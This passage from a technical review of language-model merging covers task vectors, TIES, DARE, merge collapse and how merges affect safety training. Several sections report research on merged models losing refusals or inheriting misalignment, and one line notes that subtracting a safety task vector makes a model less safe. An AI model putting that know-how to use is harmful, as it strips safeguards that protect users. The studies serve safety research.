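The traits that blended in Gemma did not always blend in other models. On MMLU-Pro, an even merge of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.148, well below the parents' average of 0.257. For Llama-3.1-8B, the merge's error was 0.049, lower than either parent's. Even a small share of the base model sharply reduced instruction following in Llama. The instruction-tuned model followed 73% of the instructions and the base model 8%, but a merge with a 0.1 share of the base followed only 39%.

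Exaggerating the instruction tuning also failed. When Hu and colleagues doubled Gemma-3-12B's task vector, instruction following fell from 77% to 10%. Personality vectors had worked at double strength, probably because training on 10,000 dialogues changes a model much less than a company's full instruction tuning does.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Developers often want to combine several values in a model rather than strengthen or weaken one. *Rewarded soups*, a method from 2023, offers a way to do this. It trains one copy of a model by reinforcement learning for each preference, then averages the copies in the proportions that earn the highest reward from a particular user. *Personalized soups*, from the same year, also combines reinforcement learning with merging, and according to Song and Zheng it lets individual users adjust a model to their own values after training. Both methods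 save developers from training a new model for every user, but they assume that behavior changes predictably with the proportions.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report scores that can be used to check this. They trained five versions each of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on pairs of better and worse answers. Three versions learned from data about helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness alone, and two from data that covered helpfulness and one of the other goals. The table compares the scores of the model made by plain averaging of the five versions with the mean of the five versions' own scores, which was calculated from the published results.

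| Model and goal | Range of the five parents | Mean of the parents | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 58.8 to 59.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, honesty | 53.3 to 56.0 | 54.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 57.1 to 74.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 40.6 to 42.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Mistral, honesty | 50.6 to 65.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 72.4 to 82.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

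Five of the six merged scores are within about 2 points of the parents' mean, which is good evidence for blending. The most informative rows are those where the parents differ widely, such as honesty in Mistral, where the parents' scores span almost 15 points and the merged model scored 1.3 points from their mean. The exception is honesty in Llama, where the merged model beat all five parents. These parents all started from the same instruction-tuned model and received only modest further training, so conditions favored blending more than they did in the merges of base and instruction-tuned models.

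Honesty and harmlessness conflicted even before merging. Training Mistral for honesty raised its honesty score from 62.2 to 65.2 but lowered its harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4. Training it for harmlessness lowered its honesty score to 59.0. Averaging such parents produces a compromise, and the overall result was unremarkable. The plain average's mean relative improvement across the three goals was 7.4% for Llama and almost zero for Mistral, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% for the best method of mixing the training data.

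Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that merging is better than mixing data, because some more selective merging methods beat data mixing. Their own method breaks each task vector into components, drops the weaker ones and gives more influence to parents with unusually large weight changes. It gained 15.0% and 3.4%. Plain blending did worse than mixed data on both models, so the results support choosing what to inherit from each parent.

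### Refusal against recognition

The same merge can also affect two kinds of safety training very differently. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical requests on a four-step scale of harmfulness. They fine-tuned another to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

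| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Mid-parent value | 38.9 | 44.4 | 86.9 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

The merged model kept nearly all the refusals but lost most of its grading ability. Three other merging methods gave the same pattern, and two of them produced models that got less than 1% of the grades correct. Picking one of four grades at random would be right about a quarter of the time, so those two models probably often gave no usable grade.

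Blending the scores behind the answers can't explain the refusals, because the earlier formula predicts a refusal rate of 20%. Choudhary and colleagues point instead to the size of the weight changes. The refuser trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, and the refuser's task vector was four to five times as large as the grader's in every layer. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so they hardly canceled each other. The refuser's training may have changed the weights much more than refusal requires, so that half of the change was still enough to produce refusals, while half of the grader's smaller change was no longer enough for grading.

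To test this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples. It refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, and the plain average refused 58.8%, still above the mid-parent value of 38.9% but much closer to it than before. Grading, however, stayed at 10.5%. The size of the weight changes seems to explain part of the result, and the original model may explain some of the rest. It already refused more than a quarter of the jailbreaks but almost never produced a grade, so grading came entirely from one parent. Such traits often collapse when the parents are averaged equally.

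These results come from one small model and one pair of tasks, and the main experiments used only equal shares. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling both task vectors to the same size before merging, which would separate the effect of vector size from the effect of how strongly the refusing model refuses.

### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. This matters in practice because people often merge models for their skill in a field such as medicine, and fine-tuning for such a skill can weaken a model's safety training.

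Later results suggest that a bad model does not always spoil a merge. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, a benign partner with an equal share almost eliminated emergent misalignment. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, refusals survived a partner that almost never refused. But a 0.1 share of the base model was enough to remove most of Gemma's improvement on ToxiGen. The outcome seems to depend on which trait only one parent has, how easily that trait fades, and how large the weight changes behind it are. If the trait is fragile, the other parent can erase it, whether it is a safe behavior or an unsafe one.

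Several remedies give safety more weight in the merge. Hammoud and colleagues generated examples of safe behavior and of the desired expertise, and used them to guide the merge. The resulting models were both expert and safe. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, Thakkar (2024) merged the task vector of a medical or financial specialist with one from safety training. The specialists became substantially safer and lost little or none of their skill. Song and Zheng describe SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers. They also warn that anyone who has the task vector for safety can subtract it to make a model less safe.

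### Between the parents outside, beyond them inside

Most of these tests cover only what a merged model writes. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, also examined its activations. They merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with versions specialized in mathematics or programming, and tested the merged models on reasoning, science and mathematics.

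The merged models mostly scored between their parents on tasks, but they scored below both parents on hard mathematics. Simple methods such as plain averaging and SLERP did better than TIES and DARE-TIES, which often produced models worse than either parent.

Sigrist and Waldis trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text, such as its grammatical structure, from the activations in the model's last layer. Across more than 160 probing tasks, they found that merged models often encoded more information about word and sentence structure than either parent. The effect was clearest in merges with the mathematics model. They suggest that the parents had learned complementary things about language and that merging combined them.

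A model's rank on the probes was a poor predictor of its rank on the tasks. The two can differ because a probe shows only that a classifier can extract some information from the activations, and the model may not use that information when it answers.

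## What happens when the parents disagree?

Some disagreements allow a compromise. Merging a polite parent with a rude one can give a moderately polite model. But if one parent sorts every list from smallest to largest and the other from largest to smallest, no sorted list lies halfway between their answers, and the merged model may follow neither rule. Gilestro argues that contradictions like this cause merges to fail, and that parents that have merely learned different things can drift far apart and still merge well. Other work from 2026 supports part of this claim, but some merges have failed without any obvious contradiction between the parents.

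### Why a convention can't be averaged

A *convention*, in Gilestro's sense, is a way of answering a class of questions. Answering two-way choices with "yes" or "no" is one convention and answering with "1" or "2" is another, but no valid answer lies halfway between "yes" and "1".

Two parents that each do a task well can produce a merged model that does it badly, even if their scores blend exactly. Suppose the task is to sort five numbers, writing them out one at a time. One parent always writes the smallest number left, and the other always writes the largest. If their scores blend evenly, the merged model picks between the two at random for each of the first four places, and the last number is whichever remains. It produces an ascending list once in 16 tries, a descending list once in 16, and otherwise a jumbled list that neither parent would write. With ten numbers, each correct order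 comes up once in 512 tries. A real model's choices can depend on what it has already written, so it may keep to the direction it started in and could do much better.

When the parents contradict each other, no single model can match both. Suppose they do so on a share c of the questions, and we mark the model twice, once by each parent's answers. It can earn at most one of the two marks on each contested question, so its average score can't exceed 1 − c/2. If the parents contradict each other on every question, the limit is 50%, which a model could reach by always giving the same parent's answer. The same limit applies to a model trained on the parents' pooled data, but a merged model can score well below it.

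### Contradictory labels and opposite sorting orders

Gilestro first tested contradictions on small image classifiers, training two copies of a network on the same images with conflicting labels for some of the categories. The average of the two made many more errors than its parents, with a barrier of 0.502. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units, which removes barriers caused by unit order, lowered the barrier only to 0.497. The same procedure cut the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001 for two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts.

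As the share of categories in conflict grew, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03, which is below the score of about 0.10 expected from random guessing among the ten labels.

He then trained pairs of language models on requests to sort a list without saying in which direction, and taught the two parents opposite conventions. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25. The merged models from three training runs scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16. The merge did worse than both parents every time, but its score ranged from a twelfth to two thirds of theirs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

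Parents that had learned different categories gave the opposite result. Each image classifier trained on categories that the other lacked, and stopped recognizing the other's. Each scored about 0.50 over all the categories, but the model made by averaging them scored 0.955, nearly twice the mid-parent value. This held at every length of training Gilestro tried, up to 6.4 times that of the base. By a simple count, these parents disagree about almost every image, because a network that no longer recognizes a category has to give its images some other label. This kind of disagreement seems to do little harm as long as one parent still recognizes the category.

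However, part of this success may come from the base model. If the parents lost the ability to recognize some categories, the base must have had it. Averaging shrinks both parents' changes, moving the network back toward the base, which could restore that ability without combining anything new the parents learned.

### The comparison with failed hybrids

In many known cases, two healthy parents produce an unhealthy or sterile child, such as the mule. The standard explanation is the *Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility*. Two populations separate, and one acquires a new version of gene A while the other acquires a new version of gene B. Each new version works well in its own population. A hybrid combines the two for the first time, and they may not work together.

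Such failures accumulate faster than the differences. If two populations have k genetic differences, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could clash, or 45 pairs for 10 differences and 190 for 20. In Gilestro's simulation of this process, hybrids did as well as their parents at first, then declined steeply as the populations diverged.

His conflict experiments have the same outcome but a different cause. The trained networks failed because he had taught them contradictory answers to the same questions. This is more like having two versions of one gene than a clash between two genes. A living hybrid would inherit one or both versions intact, whereas the merged network gets an average that may encode neither. He also looked for a true incompatibility by letting networks diverge without contradicting each other, but found none.

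### Merging collapse

Few developers would deliberately teach two models opposite conventions, but merging can also fail for models trained on ordinary tasks. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that some combinations of these models fail badly under every merging method, which they call *merging collapse*. They averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-14B, each trained on one test of language understanding. Accuracy at judging whether a review is positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. But accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.7% to 62.4%, and accuracy on WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%.

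Other merging methods also did poorly on WNLI, where the best of the five reached 19.7%. Across all the models tested, the choice of task had a very strong effect on the loss, but the choice of method had no detectable effect. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight public adapters. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%.

Dilution among eight parents could explain some of this, but it can't easily explain the WNLI result. WNLI consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that had simply lost the skill should get about half of them right. The merged model scored 12.7%, which suggests that it usually gave the opposite answer or an answer in the wrong form. A clash of conventions could cause either, but these experiments don't establish that it did.

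A merged model can also lose much of a skill that both parents have. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist, both descended from Qwen2.5-7B. The parents solved 84% and 82% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved only 22%, even though its weights contained at most a quarter of each parent's change.

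Some broken merges are easy to spot. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports that merging three versions of Llama-3-8B produced a model that repeated a row of hash marks and the words "2 weeks" whatever the input. Other merged models in the same paper gave the right answer and then repeated it many times. A test that checks only the answer would miss the repetition.

### Predicting the damage

If contradictions break merges, asking both parents the same questions should show in advance which merges will go badly. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of adapters. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained on the same questions with the same answers, and some had trained for longer on unrelated tasks. For each pair he measured the *merge penalty*, the accuracy the pair would have if each question went to the right specialist, minus the merged model's accuracy.

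The share of questions on which the parents gave different answers had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty (1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order on both measures). When he left out each training condition in turn and predicted it from the rest, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.40. Counting only confident disagreements raised the correlation only to 0.46, although it should have helped by excluding cases where one parent merely lacks the relevant knowledge.

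The similarity of the parents' weight changes was a misleading predictor. It looked like the best one in Gilestro's first set of pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. But training on the same questions pushes two models' weights in similar directions whether or not the answers agree, and in that set the pairs that shared questions were also the pairs in conflict. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions and agreed on the answers, the correlation fell to 0.03. His own predictor is far from precise, and 39 pairs were too few to show that it beats each of the alternatives.

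Other groups have also found that measures of what the parents compute do better than measures of their weights. Cao and colleagues merged 28 pairs of models and found that the distance between the parents' activations on the same inputs tracked the loss for four of five merging methods. Four measures of weight conflict, including the share of weights that had moved in opposite directions in the two parents, did not track it for any method.

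They give a geometric reason for this. Suppose the parents' activations for some input are a distance Δ apart. The midpoint is Δ/2 from each, and any other point is further from at least one of them, so a merged model can't keep its squared distance from both parents below Δ²/4. This limit is sound, but the theorem built around it assumes that the parents have linear mode connectivity, which isn't true when a merge collapses. The theorem therefore motivates the measure better than it explains the failures.

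For image models, the slopes of the loss may be the most consistent predictor of how well two models merge. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined 28 measures to predict how well each of 190 pairs of CLIP specialists would merge. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and merging method. Pairs merged better when their losses responded similarly to changes in the weights. Dropping the slope measures lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while dropping the measures of how the task vectors lie relative to each other lowered it by only about 0.01.

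Slopes can also forecast which individual answers will change, if one measures them in the right place. The first-order expansion from an earlier section uses the slopes of the output at the base model. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, used the slopes at the parent that receives the other's task vector:

f(x; θ_A + ατ_B) ≈ f(x; θ_A) + ατ_B · ∇f(x; θ_A).

θ_A is one parent's weights, τ_B is the other parent's task vector, and α is the coefficient on τ_B. For 30 combinations of CLIP specialists with α = 0.4, the forecast had a correlation of 0.75 with the drop in accuracy, while the similarity of the task vectors had a correlation of 0.12 with it. When α was 0.2, the forecast identified 82% of the answers that changed.

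Slopes measured at the base were almost useless for this, because the slopes changed direction sharply within the first 50 or so steps of fine-tuning. This helps explain why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' linearized models did so badly. For complete merges of six specialists, the new forecast misjudged accuracy by about 4 to 12 points, though measuring the slopes at two places on the way to the merged model reduced the error to between 1 and 3 points.

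### When the weights do give a warning

Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion about weights. Their score needs no test questions at all. At each weight, they compute the variance of the parents' changes, which is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. This is the variation that averaging destroys, as in Fisher's argument against blending. If I is the mean variance over many weights, K the number of parents and c the coefficient applied to the averaged change, the score is

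c√(I/K).

Among 22 merges, a threshold on this score flagged five of the seven that performed far worse than the base model and none of the 15 harmless ones. The team then predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges before testing them and got 12 right. The share of weights with opposite signs was a misleading predictor, because it tended to be higher in the harmless merges.

These findings can be reconciled, because the variance depends on the size of the parents' changes, while the similarity of two task vectors depends only on their directions. Six of the seven destructive merges combined public specialists, whose developers may have changed the weights a great deal. Size may matter most in such merges, while what the parents learned may matter more among small adapters with similar training. If so, a developer would need to check both.

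A merge can be hard to repair even when its failure is predictable. Lee and colleagues propose averaging the parents' changes and then removing all but the largest, with a cutoff that rises with the variance. On the mathematics and programming merge, this raised the score on school mathematics from 22% to 81%. On harder competition problems, the merged model scored only 30%, while the mathematics specialist scored 54%. The method prevents the collapse mainly by keeping the merged model close to its base, so the merged model still lacks much of what the specialist had learned. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that merging adapters with more attention to the geometry of their weights didn't substantially reduce interference either.

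### Is it the pair or the parent?

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will it Merge?* that some models merge well with almost any other model. Blaming a failed merge on incompatibility, by contrast, implies that the same model would do better with a different partner. The researchers trained 639 adapters, each of which corrected one factual error in a small Llama model, and merged each with random selections of the others. Adapters that had kept their fact in every earlier merge also kept it when merged with new partners, whether those partners were good or bad at merging.

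The best predictor of how much an adapter lost in merging was how close the base model had been to the right answer before training. In a second collection, adapters for tasks the base already did well also lost less. Dilution would produce this pattern, because when the base needs only a small change to get an answer right, a fraction of the adapter's change is enough.

Zhou and colleagues dispute the idea that how well a model merges depends on that model alone, because their results varied with the partner and the merging method. The findings probably differ because the tests did. Adapters that correct separate facts rarely conflict, so the choice of partner can hardly matter, but it matters a great deal for pairs taught opposite conventions.

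### One merge, two verdicts

Even the amount of interference in a single merged model can depend on how one prompts it. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) tested whether the effects of two task vectors add up. A language model gives each possible next word a score. If the parents didn't interfere, each word's score in the merged model would be

score with vector A alone + score with vector B alone − score in the base model.

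They measured interference as the gap between the merged model's probabilities and this prediction, expressed as a percentage of how far those probabilities had moved from the base model's. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they merged a programming specialist with either a safety specialist or a mathematics specialist. On programming prompts, the merge with the safety specialist had 6.0 points more interference. On mathematics prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points.

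The layout of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. On 60 public programming prompts, the difference between the two merges was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used to train the adapters, the difference fell to 0.3. They expected it to fall with a chat template that was not used in training, too, but it rose to 12.5 points. Developers often test merged models in the training template, which can hide a conflict between the parents.

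The interference may still be there in that template. Further work by Zhu suggests that the training template moves the model much further from the base, so the same interference becomes a smaller percentage of the total. Interference in this sense also doesn't have to mean wrong answers. When the researchers ran the merged models' code, the results were too uncertain to show whether the merge with more conflict was worse.

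### Does longer training of the parents do harm?

Longer training usually improves a specialist, but it also moves the parents further apart. If only contradictions break merges, this shouldn't matter much.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found that training the parents for longer can make the merged model worse. They trained image and language specialists for anywhere from 2 to 2,048 steps and merged specialists trained for the same number of steps. With full fine-tuning, the image specialists averaged 88.4% on their own tasks after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048, yet most merging methods gave better results with the weaker specialists. Plain averages of fully fine-tuned models did not get worse with longer training, but they scored lower than merges made by the other methods. Longer training did more harm to merges of adapters, including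 plain averages.

They trace the harm to memorization. Late in training, a model mostly learns examples that are unusual or wrongly labeled. They compared models that had trained on a given example with models that hadn't. Between steps 256 and 2,048, the extra confidence from having seen a hard example rose from 0.21 to 0.45, while for easy examples it stayed near zero. Merging then erased much of what the parents had memorized. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of the examples the parents got right and the merged model got wrong. Memorized oddities are private traits, so it makes sense that they fade. But leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse, so models must also learn something from those examples that survives merging.

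In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that the effect of training the parents for longer depends on the merging method. They trained adapters for Qwen 3.5 models in five subjects for up to five times as long as was best for each specialist. Plain averages lost 14 to 23 points, but the TIES method did best with parents trained well past their own optimum.

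The table shows the merged models' accuracy in these experiments and in one by Gilestro, who trained language models on unrelated tasks.

| Experiment | Parents per merge | Method | Accuracy after shorter training (%) | Accuracy after longer training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horoi and colleagues, images, full fine-tuning | 8 | TIES | 75.8 (256 steps) | 73.8 (2,048 steps) |
| Horoi and colleagues, images, adapters | 8 | Plain average | 65.4 (128 steps) | 60.3 (2,048 steps) |
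| Horoi and colleagues, images, adapters | 8 | TIES | 66.9 (128 steps) | 50.7 (2,048 steps) |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, mathematics, largest model | 5 | Plain average | 64.8 (¼ of the best length) | 20.3 (5 times the best length) |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, mathematics, largest model | 5 | TIES | 60.3 (¼ of the best length) | 66.7 (3 times the best length) |
| Gilestro, unrelated language tasks | 2 | Average | 76 (1 pass through the data) | 95 (12 passes) |

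The plain average in the fourth row scored far below the base model's 61.6%. Safety training followed the same pattern. In the largest model, the plain average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when the parents had trained for the best length and 6.0% when they had trained five times as long. With TIES, the refusal rate rose from 53.5% at the best length to a peak of 68.5% at three times that length.

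Kozodoi and colleagues disagree with Horoi and colleagues about TIES. They attribute this to their own larger models and adapters, and perhaps to a learning rate that never declined. They suggest that overtraining adds many small, inconsistent changes, which TIES can remove before averaging. But they tested only one family of models and one way of training them.

Gilestro's result may differ because he merged only two parents at a time, so the merged model kept half of each parent's change instead of a fifth or an eighth. His tasks were also computer-generated puzzles, which probably contain fewer oddities to memorize. And if longer training made the parents more accurate, the merged model could improve even while falling further short of them. His experiment shows that long training can be harmless, but it doesn't show that long training usually is.

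The clearest evidence against his broader claim comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained one copy of a base model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, which don't obviously contradict each other. Their interference score for the pair grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Further training at a higher learning rate made each specialist better in its own field but pushed the score past the threshold. The average of the two then performed far worse than the base model, as they had predicted.

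## Can a merged model inherit traits whole?

Some merging methods choose, for each weight, which parents' changes to keep instead of averaging every parent's changes, so a change that only one parent made can reach the merged model at full strength. For the weights, this is closer to particulate inheritance than to blending. A trait may still fail to pass on whole, because it can depend on many weights.

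### Trimming and voting

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is the best-known selective method. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it to keep useful changes from being diluted or canceled. It works as follows:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
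3. Average only the changes with the elected sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the base.

The table shows TIES applied to the three parents from the earlier example, without trimming and with a coefficient of 1. The last column is for Reinforced Agent Merging, a newer method explained below.

| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | TIES | Reinforced Agent Merging |
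|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

At weight 1, TIES keeps all of A's change, while a plain average would keep a third. At weight 3, TIES keeps A's direction and discards B's change. But TIES still averages changes that agree in direction, so changes of 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.4. Keeping a change whole also depends on trimming. If C had changed weight 1 by just 0.01 and that change weren't trimmed, the result would be 0.305, about half of A's change.

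Trimming itself does little harm. Yadav and colleagues found that eleven specialists performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes. Reversing the signs of those large changes ruined performance, while reversing the signs of the small ones barely affected it.

On the eight CLIP tasks, TIES merges averaged 73.6% with a smaller model and 86.0% with a larger one, compared with 70.1% and 84.5% for task arithmetic. The specialists averaged 90.5% and 94.2%, so the merged models still lacked much of their skill. TIES did worse than task arithmetic on one language model when both used default settings.

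Yadav and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see which mattered. In merges of eleven small adapters, the full method scored 70.7%. Counting the zeros in the average, which brings dilution back, lowered the score to 67.5%. Skipping the vote on signs lowered it to 69.6%, and skipping the trimming to 70.6%. Avoiding dilution therefore helped more than settling disagreements about sign in these merges, although the three steps mattered about equally in another model.

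The vote can also choose the wrong signs. A merge that instead took its signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together scored 72.0% on the test data, compared with 66.4% with elected signs and 71.4% for the specialists. This has no practical use, since anyone with the jointly trained model doesn't need the merge, but it shows how much the merge's performance depends on the direction of each change.

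TIES did much worse in Hitit and colleagues' test on public fine-tuned models, where its merges scored about the same as the base. Their settings may explain this. They kept the largest 10% of the changes and used a coefficient of 0.1, and their formula divides by the total number of parents, so a change of 0.6 made by one parent out of twelve would enter the merge as 0.005. Changes that small would leave the merged model behaving much like its base. But Hitit and colleagues chose this coefficient after comparing settings, so larger ones presumably did no better.

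### Dropping changes at random

DARE ("drop and rescale") deletes changes at random instead of trying to pick the important ones. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each change in a task vector with probability p and divide the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.6 becomes 0 nine times in ten and 6 one time in ten, so its expected value is still 0.6.

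A model can survive this because each of its units adds up many inputs, and the errors largely cancel. Let Δwⱼ be the change in the j-th weight leading into a unit and xⱼ the input it multiplies. DARE leaves the expected value of the unit's sum as it was and adds random error with a variance of

p/(1 − p) × Σ(Δwⱼxⱼ)².

The factor p/(1 − p) is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99, so the method is safe only if the individual changes are small. In most of the models Yu and colleagues tested, the changes were below 0.002, and deleting 90% of them did little harm. Deleting 99% also did little harm to a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, but it did harm the smaller versions. The method failed on a programming model when they measured its changes from a more distant ancestor, which made many of the changes larger than 0.01. Deleting just 10% then cut its score on a programming test from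 63.4% to zero.

DARE also lets the same parents produce many different merged models, something like siblings, because each run deletes different changes. With two parents and p = 0.9, both parents' changes survive at 1% of the weights, exactly one parent's at 18%, and neither's at 81%. Almost every weight that differs from the base therefore gets its change from a single parent. Yet the expected change at each weight is the same as without DARE, and if the errors cancel, the siblings behave almost identically.

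DARE should therefore make little difference to task arithmetic, and in Yu and colleagues' merge of three 13-billion-parameter specialists its effects were mixed. It raised the score on following instructions from 69.0 to 69.3 and on a programming test from 18.3% to 23.2%, but lowered the score on school mathematics from 58.5% to 56.5%. DARE helped TIES more. A TIES merge of the instruction and programming models solved none of the problems on the same programming test without DARE, and 18.3% with it.

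*Souper-Model* (2025) found that TIES and DARE preserved some abilities but caused severe losses in others, such as tool use. A plain average of carefully chosen parents gave steadier results, so choosing good parents may matter more than choosing which of their weights to keep.

### Keeping private changes at full strength

Dilution does the most damage when the parents have changed different weights. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, found that such differences are common after reinforcement learning. They examined three agents made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for programming, one for using software tools and one for remembering long texts. Counting only changes larger than 0.00001, the programming agent differed from the base model in 3.2% of its weights, the tool agent in 46.2% and the memory agent in 54.3%.

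Some of these changes were private, meaning that neither of the other agents had changed the same weight. This was true of 6.3% of the programming agent's changes, 40.8% of the tool agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's.

Yuan and colleagues then tested dilution directly. They added just the private changes of one agent to the base model and measured performance in all three fields. It rose in the agent's own field and barely changed in the others. When they shrank the private changes to a third of their size, as an even average of three parents would, most of that benefit disappeared. Interference between parents can't explain the loss, because the model contained changes from only one parent.

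Their method, *Reinforced Agent Merging* (RAM), keeps private changes at full strength and averages the shared ones over the parents that made them. Unlike TIES, it doesn't settle disagreements, so at weight 3 in the example A's 0.6 and B's −0.3 still average to 0.15. A variant called RAM+ also enlarges each parent's private changes to make up for what averaging does to its shared ones. The formula is

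λ = 1 + r × min(ρ, 2),

where λ multiplies the private changes, ρ is the number of shared changes divided by the number of private ones, and r is 0.1. For these three agents, it enlarges private changes by 11% to 20%, so the merged weights can lie outside the range of the parents' weights.

The table averages the results of twelve tests, four in each field.

| Model | Programming | Tool use | Memory | All twelve |
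|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Programming agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Tool agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| Mid-parent value | 39.0 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 53.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
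| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.5 |

Tool use is the best test of inheritance, because only one parent was good at it. The models merged with task arithmetic and TIES scored slightly above the mid-parent value, keeping 35% and 39% of the tool agent's advantage over the base model. The model merged with RAM kept all of it. Programming is a poor test, because the memory agent was as good at it as the programming agent.

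If each test went to the agent trained for it, the average score would be 64.4, so RAM about matched its specialists and RAM+ beat them by two points. Part of that lead comes from two tool tests that, judging by the possible scores, have only 16 and 24 questions. Without those tests, RAM is 0.4 points below the specialists and RAM+ is 1.3 above.

But dilution can't be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues argue that DARE also dilutes private changes, because the coefficient applied afterward has to be small. Yet DARE with task arithmetic matched the tool agent at tool use and scored 12 points higher than task arithmetic alone.

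RAM also protects a smaller share of each parent's changes as the number of parents grows, because fewer of those changes are private to one parent. When Yuan and colleagues compared five agents instead of three, the private share of the tool agent's changes fell from 40.8% to 26.1%, and the memory agent's from 47.5% to 21.9%. With enough parents, almost every change would be shared, and RAM would average nearly all of them.

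### Taking whole layers

A merged model can also inherit larger pieces, such as whole layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often 32 or more. Hobbyists have long built models by stacking layers from different parents, a practice known as *frankenmerging*. Each layer keeps its original weights. The parents don't have to share a base, but one parent's layers may not be able to use the output of another's.

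In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues automated the search for good combinations. Their method lines up the parents' layers in order, possibly several times over, and includes or skips each one. Even without repeats, two parents with 32 layers each allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. An evolutionary algorithm tries some, keeps those that score best on a set of test problems, and varies them to produce the next round.

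They also used the algorithm to choose the proportions for mixing the parents' weights at each layer, which they describe as "akin to blending colors". They first evolved a mixture of the weights of one Japanese language model and two mathematics models. They then evolved a further model by rearranging layers, with that mixture as one of the source models. According to their employer, Sakana AI (2024), both evolved models solved far more mathematics problems in Japanese than any of the three original models. The researchers had tried to merge such models by hand and failed.

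These results are good evidence that selecting among many candidate merges works, but weaker evidence that layers pass on skills whole, because the first success came from mixing weights and the second built on it. Akiba and colleagues also found that repeating or reordering layers could harm performance. Each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so it may not work in a different position.

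### Routing against averaging

Routing preserves much more because it keeps the specialists separate, so they can't dilute or interfere with each other. It was the best method in Lotfi and colleagues' comparison of adapters.

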